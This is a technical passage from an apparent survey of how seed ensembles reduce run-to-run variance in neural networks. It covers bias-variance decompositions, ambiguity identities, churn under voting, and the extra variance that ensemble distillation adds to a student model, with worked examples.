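Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested the law on image classifiers in *ELODI*. They trained 256 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different seeds and split the copies into two halves. They then drew a random ensemble from each half, averaged its logits for a given image, and measured the distance between the two averages. Over many draws, the distances matched those from a normal distribution whose covariance is inversely proportional to the ensemble size.

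### Shared error

Let $\mu$ be the average output over all possible seeds and $y$ the correct value. The expected squared error of the ensemble is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

The first term is the shared error, which even an ensemble of infinitely many seeds would make, so it does not depend on $K$. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) defines bias over initializations this way. Suppose the correct value is 1 and the models predict 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single model then has an expected squared error of 0.13, an ensemble of four has 0.10, and no ensemble can get below 0.09.

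An ensemble can therefore be very consistent and still wrong. Two large ensembles built from separate seeds would both predict about 0.7, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

### When the data change as well

A developer who retrains a model has often collected new data in the meantime. The model's output then depends on the dataset $D$ as well as on the seed $s$, and one can write it as a sum of four parts:

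$$f(D,s)=m+a(D)+b(s)+c(D,s).$$

Here $m$ is the average over all datasets and seeds, $a$ is the effect of the dataset averaged over seeds, $b$ is the effect of the seed averaged over datasets, and $c$ is whatever depends on the particular combination of dataset and seed. The last three parts average to zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances $V_D$, $V_S$ and $V_{SD}$ add up to the total variance. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) proves that this is the only way to split the variance that treats both sources alike and stays consistent when one averages over either.

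All members of a seed ensemble train on the same dataset, so $a(D)$ is identical in each of them and survives the averaging. The other two effects differ from member to member and partly cancel:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f)=V_D+\frac{V_S+V_{SD}}{K}.$$

If $V_D$ is 4 and the other two terms add up to 6, a single model has a variance of 10, an ensemble of four has 5.5, and one of 16 has about 4.4. Adding more seeds brings the variance closer to 4 but never below it.

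Textbooks usually give this result in terms of the correlation $\rho$ between members, each with total variance $V$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f)=\rho V+\frac{(1-\rho)V}{K}.$$

The two formulas are equivalent because the covariance between two members is $V_D$, so $\rho=V_D/V$, which is 0.4 in the example. Whether the members of an ensemble are independent depends on what is allowed to vary. They are correlated here because a different dataset would have shifted all of them together. With the data held fixed, the correlation is zero and the formula reduces to the $1/K$ law.

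Earlier work often split the variance into only two parts. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) computes the variance over seeds for each fixed training set, averages it over training sets, and calls the result the variance due to optimization. This equals $V_S+V_{SD}$, the part that a seed ensemble reduces. Adlam and Pennington object to the label because one could equally well fix the seed first, which would assign $V_{SD}$ to the data.

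The interaction term, $V_{SD}$, can be large. Adlam and Pennington calculated all the terms for random-feature regression, a simplified network in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the last layer learns. The test error of such a model peaks sharply when it has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. They showed that $V_{SD}$ causes this peak because it grows without limit there, while $V_S$ and $V_D$ stay finite. Averaging over either seeds or datasets therefore shrinks the peak. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) also found that averaging ten random-feature models trained on the same data shrinks it.

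Adlam and Pennington also found that, for a fixed number of training runs, the best ratio of independent datasets to seeds is $V_D/V_S$. With $V_D=4$, $V_S=1$ and 100 runs, that means 20 datasets with five seeds each. In their model, extra seeds helped more when the network was narrow and extra datasets helped more when it was wide, though real networks need not follow this pattern.

The term that survives averaging also includes anything else the members share. If they all start from one pretrained model, the pretraining run acts like the dataset in the formula. In the refusal experiment of Chang and colleagues, the post-training seed accounted for roughly 19% of the variance in the average non-refusal rate. Averaging that rate over an ensemble of four models that differ only in post-training seed would therefore remove about 14% of the total variance, and a larger ensemble could remove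 at most about 19%.

### Disagreement and the ensemble's error

The $1/K$ law describes what happens on average over random seeds. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity that holds exactly for any given ensemble and input:

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1K\sum_i(f_i-y)^2-\frac1K\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call ambiguity. This follows from writing $f_i-y$ as $(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$, squaring it, and averaging over the members. The cross terms cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero. Since the disagreement cannot be negative, the ensemble's squared error is never higher than the average for its members, though it can be higher than that of the best member.

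Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, has a similar identity if the ensemble averages logits. *Combining Predictors* derives such a result for what it calls the logarithmic opinion pool, and Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend the approach to a wide family of losses. Averaging logits gives the distribution

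$$\bar p(y)=\frac1Z\prod_i p_i(y)^{1/K},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the ensemble's log loss is the mean log loss of its members plus $\ln Z$. The mean divergence of the members from $\bar p$ works out as $-\ln Z$, so

$$-\ln\bar p(y)=\frac1K\sum_i\big[-\ln p_i(y)\big]-\frac1K\sum_i\operatorname{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_i).$$

KL divergence is never negative, so the ensemble again does at least as well as its average member.

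Suppose "yes" is correct in the earlier example, where the three members gave it probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Loss and averaging method | Mean loss of members | Disagreement | Loss of ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, averaged probabilities | 0.377 | 0.056 | 0.321 |
| Log loss, averaged logits | 1.108 | 0.157 | 0.951 |

An ensemble that averages probabilities also has a log loss no higher than its members' average, but the size of the gain then depends on which answer is correct. Wood and colleagues note that either way of averaging can work better in practice.

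The squared-error identity agrees with the $1/K$ law. The expected disagreement among $K$ members is $(1-1/K)\sigma^2$. Subtracting it from a single model's expected error, $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, leaves $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2/K$. Averaging two members therefore removes half of the seed variance, and averaging five removes 80%.

This gives a rough way to estimate how much further a larger ensemble could reduce the error. In the earlier insurance-pricing example, averaging five seeds lowered the error by 0.00036. If that reduction is 80% of what is possible, an unlimited number of seeds would lower it by only another 0.00009. The rule is approximate for the loss used there, but more seeds would clearly help very little.

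Disagreement can be measured without knowing the correct answers, and it sets a lower limit on the members' mean squared error. High disagreement on an input therefore means that the members are doing badly there. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that low disagreement doesn't show the members are accurate, since they may all make the same mistake.

The identity is also a reason to try increasing disagreement on purpose. Krogh and Vedelsby did so by training five small networks on different parts of a set of 200 examples. Holding out 40 examples from each network gave about the same ensemble error as holding out none, because the members' own errors rose enough to offset the added disagreement. Shamir and Coviello (2020), in *Anti-Distillation*, instead add a training penalty that pushes the members' outputs apart. If this makes the members' deviations negatively correlated, the variance of their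 average can fall below $\sigma^2/K$. They report that the penalty made the ensemble's predictions considerably more reproducible, although such members are no longer independent runs of the original recipe.

Wood and colleagues warn against treating disagreement as a goal in itself, because it lowers the ensemble's loss only if the members do not get worse. In one of their tests, on the digit-recognition dataset MNIST, small networks disagreed with each other more than larger ones did, but their ensembles had a higher loss. Shamir and Coviello note that if an ensemble may use no more parameters than a single network, each member has to be narrower, and the ensemble can be less accurate than the single network.

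### Why accuracy can get worse

In the three-member example, both losses improved, but the ensemble wrongly answered "no" with either averaging method, even though two of the three members were right.

The guarantees depend on a convex loss, one for which the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. Squared error and log loss are convex, but classification error is not, since it jumps from 0 to 1 when the prediction crosses the decision threshold. Wood and colleagues prove that, for any method of combining the members, no formula can give the change in classification error from their disagreement alone, because the same disagreement can help or hurt depending on the correct label.

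*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) shows that adding members to an ensemble never raises its expected loss when the loss is convex. With classification error, past some ensemble size, adding members keeps improving the ensemble if an infinitely large ensemble would give the correct answer, and keeps making it worse otherwise.

Ensembles usually improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that averaging eight members lowered the error rate on ImageNet from 30.2% to 26.3% for ResNet-18 and from 24.7% to 22.4% for ResNet-50. Calibration, the property behind Jordan's argument about churn, can explain such gains. Under calibration, on two-class inputs where a share $q$ of the runs votes for one class, a single run's expected error rate is $2q(1-q)$, as in Jordan's derivation. A majority vote's error rate is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, which is never higher. With $q=0.7$, the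 expected error rate is 42% for a single run and 30% for the vote.

Calibration on ordinary test data does not always carry over to other kinds of input. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models were between 5% and 55% accurate on sentences where their shortcut gives the wrong answer. Most of the models must have been wrong more often than right on these sentences, so a vote among them would probably do worse than the average model.

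### Voting amplifies majorities

The same effect decides what voting does to a fault that appears with some seeds and not with others. Suppose that a share $q$ of seeds produces a model that gives a particular wrong answer to an input, and that all other seeds give the right one. A vote of five independent members is wrong if at least three have the fault, which happens with probability

$$10q^3(1-q)^2+5q^4(1-q)+q^5.$$

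| Share of seeds with the fault | Vote of 5 wrong | Vote of 25 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

Majority voting makes a fault rarer if only a minority of seeds have it and more common if most do. When 60% of seeds have the fault, two single models give different answers 48% of the time. Two five-member ensembles differ 43% of the time, and two 25-member ensembles differ 26% of the time. Larger ensembles are more consistent across retraining, but mostly because they agree on the wrong answer.

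The 5.8% does not apply when logits are averaged, because one very confident member can outweigh the rest. If four members give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the faulty one gives it 0.001, averaging their logits gives that answer a probability of 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong. When 20% of seeds have such a fault, at least one of five members has it 67% of the time, so the ensemble would be wrong far more often than a single model.

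### Churn falls unevenly

Averaging also reduces churn much more on some inputs than on others. Consider a decision between two answers that depends on whether a score is above or below a threshold. Let the margin $d$ be the distance between the average score over all seeds and the threshold, and let the score vary between seeds with a normal distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $K$ members reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt K$, so the ensemble lands on the less common side of the threshold with probability

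$$q=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt K}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two separately trained ensembles give different answers with probability $2q(1-q)$.

| Margin | One model | $K=4$ | $K=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $0.1\sigma$ | 50% | 49% | 45% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 43% | 27% | 4% |
| $1\sigma$ | 27% | 4% | 0.01% |

At a margin of half the seed standard deviation, churn falls from 43% for single models to 27% for ensembles of four and 4% for ensembles of 16. At a margin of zero, it stays at 50% at any ensemble size. The two ensembles' scores move closer together, but each is still equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold.

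Total churn on a test set depends on how many inputs lie close to the threshold. If margins are spread evenly around zero, the band of inputs that can still change sides narrows in proportion to $\sigma/\sqrt K$, and churn shrinks with it. Halving the churn then takes four times as many members, whereas halving the variance takes only twice as many.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues fit this account fairly well. The researchers counted negative flips, inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one got wrong. On a news-classification task, the rate of negative flips was 0.934% between two BERT models and 0.263% between two ensembles of eight. Ensembling thus reduced the rate by a factor of 3.6, compared with 2.8 for the square-root rule and 8 for the variance. All the models started from the same pretrained weights, so the result covers only the randomness of fine-tuning.

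Zhao and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 models to tell two dog breeds apart and plotted the logits of individual test images. Some of the images whose predicted breed flipped between single models were close to the decision boundary, while others were far from it but their logits had moved a long way. Fewer of the far images flipped between ensembles of three. This matches the table, where averaging removes flips quickly for inputs with a wide margin and slowly for those near the threshold.

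When the old and new models have different architectures, their average outputs over seeds differ too, and averaging over seeds cannot remove the flips this causes. Zhao and colleagues found that the flip rate between such models levels off above zero as the ensembles grow. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 gave 4.30% negative flips between single models and 1.95% between ensembles of eight.

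### Sampling randomness can increase

The ensembles discussed so far give a fixed answer to each input. A language model that samples its answers at random can also vary from one sample to the next, and averaging over seeds can increase this variation.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Half of all seeds produce a model that gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the other half produce a model with these probabilities reversed. Two draws from the same model agree with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. An ensemble that averages one model of each kind gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so two draws from it agree only half the time.

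The total amount of randomness has not changed. If $p$ is the probability that a model gives to the first answer and $\bar p$ is its average over seeds, the variance of a single draw from a newly trained model (counting the first answer as 1 and the second as 0) is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]+\operatorname{Var}(p).$$

The first term on the right is the sampling variance and the second is the seed variance. In the example, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.09 and 0.16. Averaging the probabilities of $K$ members reduces the seed variance to $0.16/K$ and raises the sampling variance to $0.25-0.16/K$. With four members, the seed variance is 0.04 and the sampling variance is 0.21.

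Someone who asks a question once before retraining and once after may therefore notice no improvement. Draws from two single models with independent seeds agree 50% of the time, and so do draws from two independent ensembles of any size, as long as the ensembles average probabilities.

Averaging several answers from one model does the opposite. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In each answer, the model gave its own probabilities for the options. Averaging up to 32 answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged, while the bias stayed the same. This is the $1/K$ law again, but for sampling randomness in a fixed model. The remaining bias includes any error peculiar to that model's training run, which more samples cannot remove.

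Always choosing the most probable answer removes sampling randomness but brings back the threshold. In the example, the two kinds of seed are equally common, so the average over all seeds gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The margin is therefore zero, and two retrained ensembles, each with an odd number of members, would choose different answers half the time.

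## How an ensemble is distilled and what variance the student adds

A student inherits the seed variance left in its teacher ensemble, and its own training run adds more. Training more teachers reduces only the inherited variance. The added variance depends on the inputs used for distillation, the student's capacity and how well its training works.

### Soft targets

To distill a classifier, an engineer runs the ensemble on a set of inputs, called the transfer set, and records its average probabilities, called soft targets. The transfer set can be the original training data, new inputs without labels, or both. If $\bar p(y|x)$ is the ensemble's average probability for answer $y$ on input $x$ and $q(y|x)$ is the student's, the student trains to minimise

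$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_y \bar p(y|x)\ln\frac{\bar p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\Big].$$

This is the KL divergence between the ensemble and the student, averaged over the transfer set. The mean divergence between the individual members and the student equals $\mathcal L$ plus the members' mean divergence from their own average, which does not depend on the student. An engineer can therefore train the student on one randomly chosen member at a time, which makes the training steps noisier but leaves the best solution unchanged.

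*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) added a temperature $\tau$, which divides the logits before the network converts them into probabilities. Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are 5, 2 and 0. At $\tau=1$ the probabilities are 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006, so the target is almost an ordinary label. At $\tau=4$ they are 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16, and the loss depends much more on how the ensemble ranks the wrong answers. The student uses the same temperature in training and $\tau=1$ afterwards.

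Many recipes also include the correct labels:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\big[-\ln q(y_{\text{true}}|x)\big]+\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_\tau\,\|\,q_\tau).$$

The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperature. Any weight on the labels makes the student match the ensemble's outputs less closely, though it may improve the student's accuracy.

*Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) compared single models, ensembles and students on three tasks. The ensembles had ten members for the image and translation tasks and six for the speech task.

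| Task and measure | Single model | Student | Ensemble | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 75.9% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 35% |
| English–German translation, BLEU score | 28.8 | 29.4 | 30.1 | 46% |
| Speech recognition, word error rate (lower is better) | 6.1% | 6.2% | 4.2% | None |

These figures describe average quality, so they don't show how much the students differ from each other. Several students could all fall short of the ensemble in the same way.

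### Less noise in the training objective

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* that soft targets help by reducing the variance of the student's loss. Suppose 70% of photographs that look like a certain blurred image show cats, and the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.8. With ordinary labels, the student's log loss on such an image is 0.22 if the label is "cat" and 1.61 if it is not, so the loss has a mean of 0.64 and a variance of 0.40. With a soft target of 0.7, the loss is always 0.64.

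For a loss $\ell$ computed from ordinary labels, the law of total variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ell)=\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb E[\ell\,|\,x]\big)+\mathbb E_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(\ell\,|\,x)\big].$$

Training on exact class probabilities removes the label noise and leaves the expected loss unchanged. A real teacher's probabilities also remove the label noise, but they are inexact and so introduce a bias. Distillation helps when this bias adds less error than the label noise did. Averaging teachers trained with different seeds reduces only the part of the bias that comes from a single teacher's seed.

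The argument concerns randomness in the labels, which belongs to the dataset, rather than randomness from the seed, so it does not prove that two students of the same teacher will agree. Less label noise in each minibatch might still help them agree by making the order of the data matter less.

### Distilling a text generator

A text generator outputs a probability distribution over the next token at every position, so the same loss can apply at each position. The methods differ in where the text comes from.

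- In token-level distillation, the text comes from a dataset, and the student matches the teacher's distribution after every prefix.
- In sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush introduced in 2016, the teacher writes complete answers and the student trains on them like ordinary text. The student needs only the teacher's words, not its probabilities.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token. The student therefore gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

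The choice of loss affects which differences from the teacher the student corrects. A common on-policy loss uses only the token the student wrote. If the student gives that token probability $p_S$ and the teacher gives it $p_T$, the gradient on the token's logit is $-(\ln p_T-\ln p_S)(1-p_S)$. The factor $1-p_S$ makes this gradient tiny when the student is confident. With $p_S=0.95$ and $p_T=0.6$, it is 0.023. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* proposes a loss whose gradient is $p_S-p_T$, which is 0.35 here.

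In its main experiment, the student assigned a probability above 0.9 to about 72% of the tokens. These tokens supplied 2.4% of the total gradient with the common loss and 46.5% with the new one. The new loss raised the student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.4 to 51.8. Both gradients vanish when student and teacher agree, so the two students differed because of how training proceeded rather than because the losses had different targets.

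### Mixing incompatible continuations

An ensemble of text generators usually averages its members' distributions one token at a time. This can combine parts of answers that do not belong together.

Suppose two members answer a question about a distance. One always writes "8 km" and the other always writes "5 miles", and both are right. Averaging their probabilities gives "8" and "5" a probability of 0.5 each as the first token. If the ensemble draws "8", the first member continues with "km". The second member would never have written "8", but it must still supply a distribution for the next token. If it gives "miles" a probability of 0.9, the average probability of "miles" is 0.45. If the same happens in reverse after "5", 45% of the ensemble's answers will be "8 miles" or "5 km", wrong answers that neither member would write alone.

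The problem comes from giving both members equal weight throughout. Drawing one member at random and letting it write the whole answer would never produce "8 miles". To get the same result token by token, the ensemble has to weight each member by the probability it gave to the text so far:

$$w_i(y_{<t})=\frac{p_i(y_{<t})}{\sum_j p_j(y_{<t})}.$$

After "8", the first member has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. For sequence-level distillation, an engineer can avoid calculating these weights by having a randomly chosen member answer each prompt. The student then learns to give either answer, so its answers still vary between samples.

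*MOPD-Router* (2026) offers some evidence that equal weights can be a poor choice. It used on-policy distillation to combine three language models, specialised in mathematics, code and following instructions, into one student. A student with 4 billion parameters averaged 47.9 on nine benchmarks when each teacher's correction had the same weight at every token, and 53.8 when the weights depended on how well each correction matched that teacher's speciality. The specialists probably differ more than models from different seeds would, so the loss from equal weights may be smaller in a seed ensemble. No known study compares token averaging with whole-answer sampling for teachers that differ only in their seed.

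### The variance of the whole pipeline

By the law of total variance given earlier, the pipeline variance is the student variance plus the variation from the teachers. Let $\bar f$ be the output of an ensemble of $K$ teachers, each with seed variance $\sigma^2$, and let $v$ be the student variance. If the student's output $f$, averaged over the student's own seeds $s$, equals the ensemble's output, then

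$$\operatorname{Var}_T\big(\mathbb E_s[f\,|\,T]\big)=\operatorname{Var}(\bar f)=\frac{\sigma^2}{K},$$

and the pipeline variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+v.$$

If a single run has a variance of 1 and the student adds a variance of 0.3, an ensemble of eight teachers has a variance of 0.125 and the student distilled from it has a total variance of 0.425.

| Teachers | Ensemble variance | Student's pipeline variance |
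|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.425 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.3625 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.3 |

In this example, the student's variance cannot fall below 0.3, however many teachers are used. Distilling a single model gives a higher variance than an ordinary training run, because the student inherits all of its teacher's variance and adds its own. Two teachers are enough to bring the variance below that of an ordinary run. If $v$ were larger than $\sigma^2$, no number of teachers would be enough.

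The table also shows that reducing the student variance by a quarter lowers the total variance by 0.075, slightly more than the 0.0625 gained by going from eight teachers to 16, which doubles the compute needed to train teachers. Training several students and averaging them divides $v$ by the number of students, but then several models have to run for every prediction. Distilling those students into one would add a new student variance.

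The formula depends on these assumptions:

- The teachers' seeds and the student's seed are independent, and the data stay fixed.
- The student's average output over its own seeds equals the ensemble's output.
- The student variance does not depend on the number of teachers.
- As with the $1/K$ law, the variance is that of the averaged quantity, not of labels or accuracy scores.

The assumption about the student's average is the least safe. Suppose the student reproduces only part of each difference between ensembles, so that its average output is $b+c\bar f$ for some constants $b$ and $c$. The pipeline variance is then $c^2\sigma^2/K+v$. With $c=0.8$ and the other numbers as before, the variance falls from 0.425 to 0.38. The student is more consistent because it copies its teacher less faithfully, and all students may share an error that the ensemble did not have. A low pipeline variance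 therefore does not prove that distillation succeeded.

A study of DNA models suggests that real students can depart from the formula. In *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how strongly a stretch of DNA regulates gene activity. The ensembles' performance levelled off at about ten members and the students' at about five teachers, and the gap between them widened as the ensembles grew further. If $v$ were constant and the student faithful, each added teacher would lower the squared error of both by the same amount, and the gap would stay the same. The comparison is indirect because predictive performance is not the same as variance, but it suggests that the students could not match the ensembles' later improvements.

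### What sets the student variance

Comparing one student with its teacher gives an upper limit on the student variance. For a fixed teacher output $\bar f$,

$$\mathbb E_s\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E_s[f]-\bar f\big)^2+v.$$

The mismatch between a student and its teacher consists of an error common to all of that teacher's students and the student variance $v$. Separating the two requires a second student, because half the squared difference between two students of the same teacher equals $v$ on average.

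*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often image-classifying students gave the same top answer as their teacher and how far their probabilities diverged. Students often differed considerably from the teacher, even when they had the same architecture and could in principle have copied it exactly. Limited capacity therefore cannot fully explain the mismatch, although it may contribute when a student is much smaller than its teachers.

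The cause was largely optimisation. The students failed to match the teacher even on their training inputs, so training had stopped short of the best solution. A student that started close enough to the teacher's own weights did match it. This remedy does not carry over to an ensemble, because usually no single set of weights gives the ensemble's outputs. When training ends at an imperfect solution, the seed can influence which one it reaches. Stanton and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a large student variance, but they do not measure it.

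Disagreement between a student and its teacher can be useful. A student with the same architecture as its single teacher, for example, can become more accurate than the teacher only by disagreeing with it. But every disagreement that depends on the student's seed reduces consistency across retraining.

The transfer data matter because the student learns the ensemble's behaviour only on the inputs it sees. Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues tested this by altering DNA sequences in three ways, ranging from random changes at 5% of positions to complete shuffling. Students matched the ensemble's predictions on the altered sequences more closely than ordinarily trained networks did. The match improved further when the students had also trained on altered sequences with the ensemble's predictions as targets, and improved somewhat more when those alterations resembled the ones in the test. Because the mismatch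 between student and ensemble is an upper limit on $v$, this training also lowers that limit.

The training data left open whether McCoy and colleagues' BERT models would rely on shared words or on word order, and the models differed in which they used. Both strategies produce nearly the same targets on ordinary sentence pairs, so if a transfer set contains only such pairs, the student's seed may again determine which strategy it learns. Averaging many teachers would not help, because the student would be trained on their average only for inputs where the strategies agree. Adding pairs with swapped subjects and objects to the transfer set would pass on the ensemble's behaviour on those pairs, whether or not it was correct. No known experiment has tested these predictions.

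### Student variance with a fixed teacher

The recent paper *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* reports a three-seed test for each of two losses, using a language model with 1.7 billion parameters as the student. It also reports three evaluations of the student before any distillation, which show how much the average score varies through sampling randomness alone.

| Model | Mean of five benchmarks | Standard deviation over three runs |
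|---|---|---|
| Before distillation, evaluated three times | 28.87 | 0.15 |
| Common loss, three training seeds | 44.44 | 0.16 |
| Bernoulli loss, three training seeds | 51.62 | 0.18 |

The students' scores varied by about 0.2 points, hardly more than those of a model that had not been retrained. Sampling randomness may therefore account for most of the spread. The spread was wider on single benchmarks. With the Bernoulli loss, the largest spread was 1.34 points, on the mathematics test AMC23, but re-evaluating the undistilled student on that test gave a spread of 2.17 points.

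*MOPD-Router* retrained its 4-billion-parameter student with three seeds for each of three methods while the teachers stayed fixed. The standard deviations of the average over nine benchmarks ranged from 0.12 to 0.38 points.

These small values do not show that student variance is generally small. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation of 0.18 is 0.09 to 1.1, assuming normally distributed scores. All the students started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only the last stage of training. The figures are also averages over many questions, which can hide churn. For instance, the accuracy of Ryabinin and colleagues' ImageNet students varied by about 0.1 points, no less than that of separately trained single models.

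To measure the variance of the whole pipeline, one would run a nested experiment that trains several ensembles from new seeds and distills each into several students. The variance among students of the same ensemble estimates $v$. The variance among the per-ensemble student averages estimates the teachers' contribution plus $v/S$, where $S$ is the number of students per ensemble. Five ensembles of eight teachers, with three students per ensemble, would take 55 training runs.

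### A theorem on distilling a vote

*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) proves that, under strict conditions, a majority vote of text generators can be distilled into a single generator. Each generator is a fixed rule that gives one next token for any text. The training data are $n$ prompts, each with a complete, correct chain of $L$ tokens. A generator fails on a prompt if any token in the chain it generates is wrong.

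The members come from bagging, a method that trains each model on a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. At each position, the ensemble writes the token that most members choose. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its failure rate is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $d$, the graph dimension, measures how flexible the class of possible generators is. The bound does not grow with the length of the chain, whereas the failure rate of a single generator that fits all the training data can grow with $\log L$. A single generator has to be right at every position. The vote needs only a majority to be right at each position, and different members can be wrong at different points. Token-by-token voting works here because every prompt has exactly one correct continuation, unlike the question with answers in kilometres and miles.

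The required number of members is $\log_2(2L/\delta)$, rounded up, with a minimum of four. For chains of a million tokens and $\delta=0.01$, that is 28. To replace them with one model, the ensemble answers $n_u$ new prompts, and the student is the generator in the class that reproduces the most chains exactly. If the ensemble's failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, the student's is at most

$$5\varepsilon+\frac{9}{n_u}\Big(d\log(2n_uL+1)+\log\frac8\delta\Big),$$

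again with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof has four steps.

1. The correct generator belongs to the class and differs from the ensemble only on prompts where the ensemble fails. On the transfer set, it therefore mismatches at most about $2\varepsilon$ of the chains, allowing for chance.
2. The student has the fewest mismatches of any generator in the class, so it does at least as well.
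3. A standard statistical bound limits the student's mismatch on new prompts to twice its mismatch on the transfer set, or $4\varepsilon$, plus a term that shrinks with $n_u$.
4. The ensemble itself is wrong on up to $\varepsilon$ of the prompts, which brings the total to $5\varepsilon$.

For an ensemble trained on $n$ prompts with chains of $L$ tokens, about $n\log(nL)$ new prompts, without correct answers, are enough for distillation to preserve the ensemble's error bound up to a constant factor. With 10,000 training prompts and chains of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly 161,000 new prompts.

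The theorem bounds error rather than variance between runs, but this indirectly limits churn, since two students that each fail on at most 2% of prompts can differ on at most 4%. The members of the theorem's ensemble differ because they train on resampled data. Its training rule is deterministic, so a seed ensemble trained with it would consist of identical copies. The members of a seed ensemble share one dataset, so they could also share mistakes that would have differed under resampling. The proof also assumes that the class contains a perfect generator and that the student's training finds the best match. Stanton and colleagues' students did not meet the second assumption.

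### Students that report disagreement

Ordinary distillation passes on the ensemble's average prediction but not how much its members differed. An average probability of 0.6 could come from ten members that all output 0.6 or from ten whose outputs range from 0.2 to 1. Ensemble distribution distillation trains the student to reproduce this spread as well as the average.

For classification, the student can output the parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_C$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities for $C$ classes. Its mean for class $k$ is $m_k=\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters, and its variance is $m_k(1-m_k)/(\alpha_0+1)$. With a mean of 0.6, the standard deviation between members is 0.05 when $\alpha_0=100$ and 0.2 when $\alpha_0=5$.

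The original method fits this distribution to the members' outputs by maximum likelihood. Ryabinin and colleagues found that it did not converge on tasks with thousands of classes, because the many very unlikely classes dominated the gradient. They instead summarised each set of outputs as a Dirichlet distribution with a matching mean and spread, then trained the student to match that summary by minimising the reverse KL divergence, which puts the student's distribution first. On ImageNet, their student reached 77.1% accuracy, the same as a student from ordinary distillation.

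The student reproduced the ensemble's disagreement less well on unfamiliar images. Ryabinin and colleagues tested whether disagreement could separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from images of classes absent from the training data. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the ensemble scored 61.2 and the student 53.2. On difficult photographs of familiar classes, the scores were closer, at 87.2 and 84.7.

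DEGU, the method of Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues, applies the idea to numerical predictions. The student learns to predict both the mean and the standard deviation of the predictions from a seed ensemble of ten networks with different random initial weights. Its predicted standard deviations correlated strongly with the ensemble's. Attribution maps, which score how much each DNA letter contributes to a prediction, also varied less between students with different initial weights than between ordinarily trained networks.

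The reported spread estimates $\sigma^2$ for a given input, not the student's own pipeline variance, $\sigma^2/K+v$. The estimate may also change when an engineer retrains the student.

### Averaging weights instead of outputs

Other ways to end up with one model include codistillation, in which several models train side by side to match each other, and averaging the members' weights. Averaging takes the least compute. It needs no transfer set or student, so it adds no student variance.

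Averaging the weights of networks trained from different initial weights usually fails. For example, one network might have two hidden units, $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=x_2$, and output $h_1-h_2$. A second network computes the same function with the units swapped, so $h_1=x_2$, $h_2=x_1$, and the output is $h_2-h_1$. Averaging their weights sets both output weights to zero, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Reordering the units to match would fix this example, but in Kwok and colleagues' experiments it did not remove the loss barrier between separate runs.

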